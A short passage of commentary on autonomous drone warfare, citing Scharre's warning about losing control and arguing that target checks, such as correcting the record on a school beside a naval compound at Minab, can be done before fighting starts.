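The problem is hardest when an enemy automates everything and accepts the mistakes. Scharre warns that both sides may then lose control, which is a good reason to seek an agreement but does not help a commander whose enemy has refused one. That commander may have to give machines more authority in a fight between drones than anyone would like.

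Many checks can be done before the fighting starts, when an hour's delay doesn't help the enemy. Analysts can photograph buildings, correct databases and decide who may order a halt. The wall between the Minab school and the naval compound was visible by October 2016, so the American military had more than nine years to correct the record without delaying any strikes.
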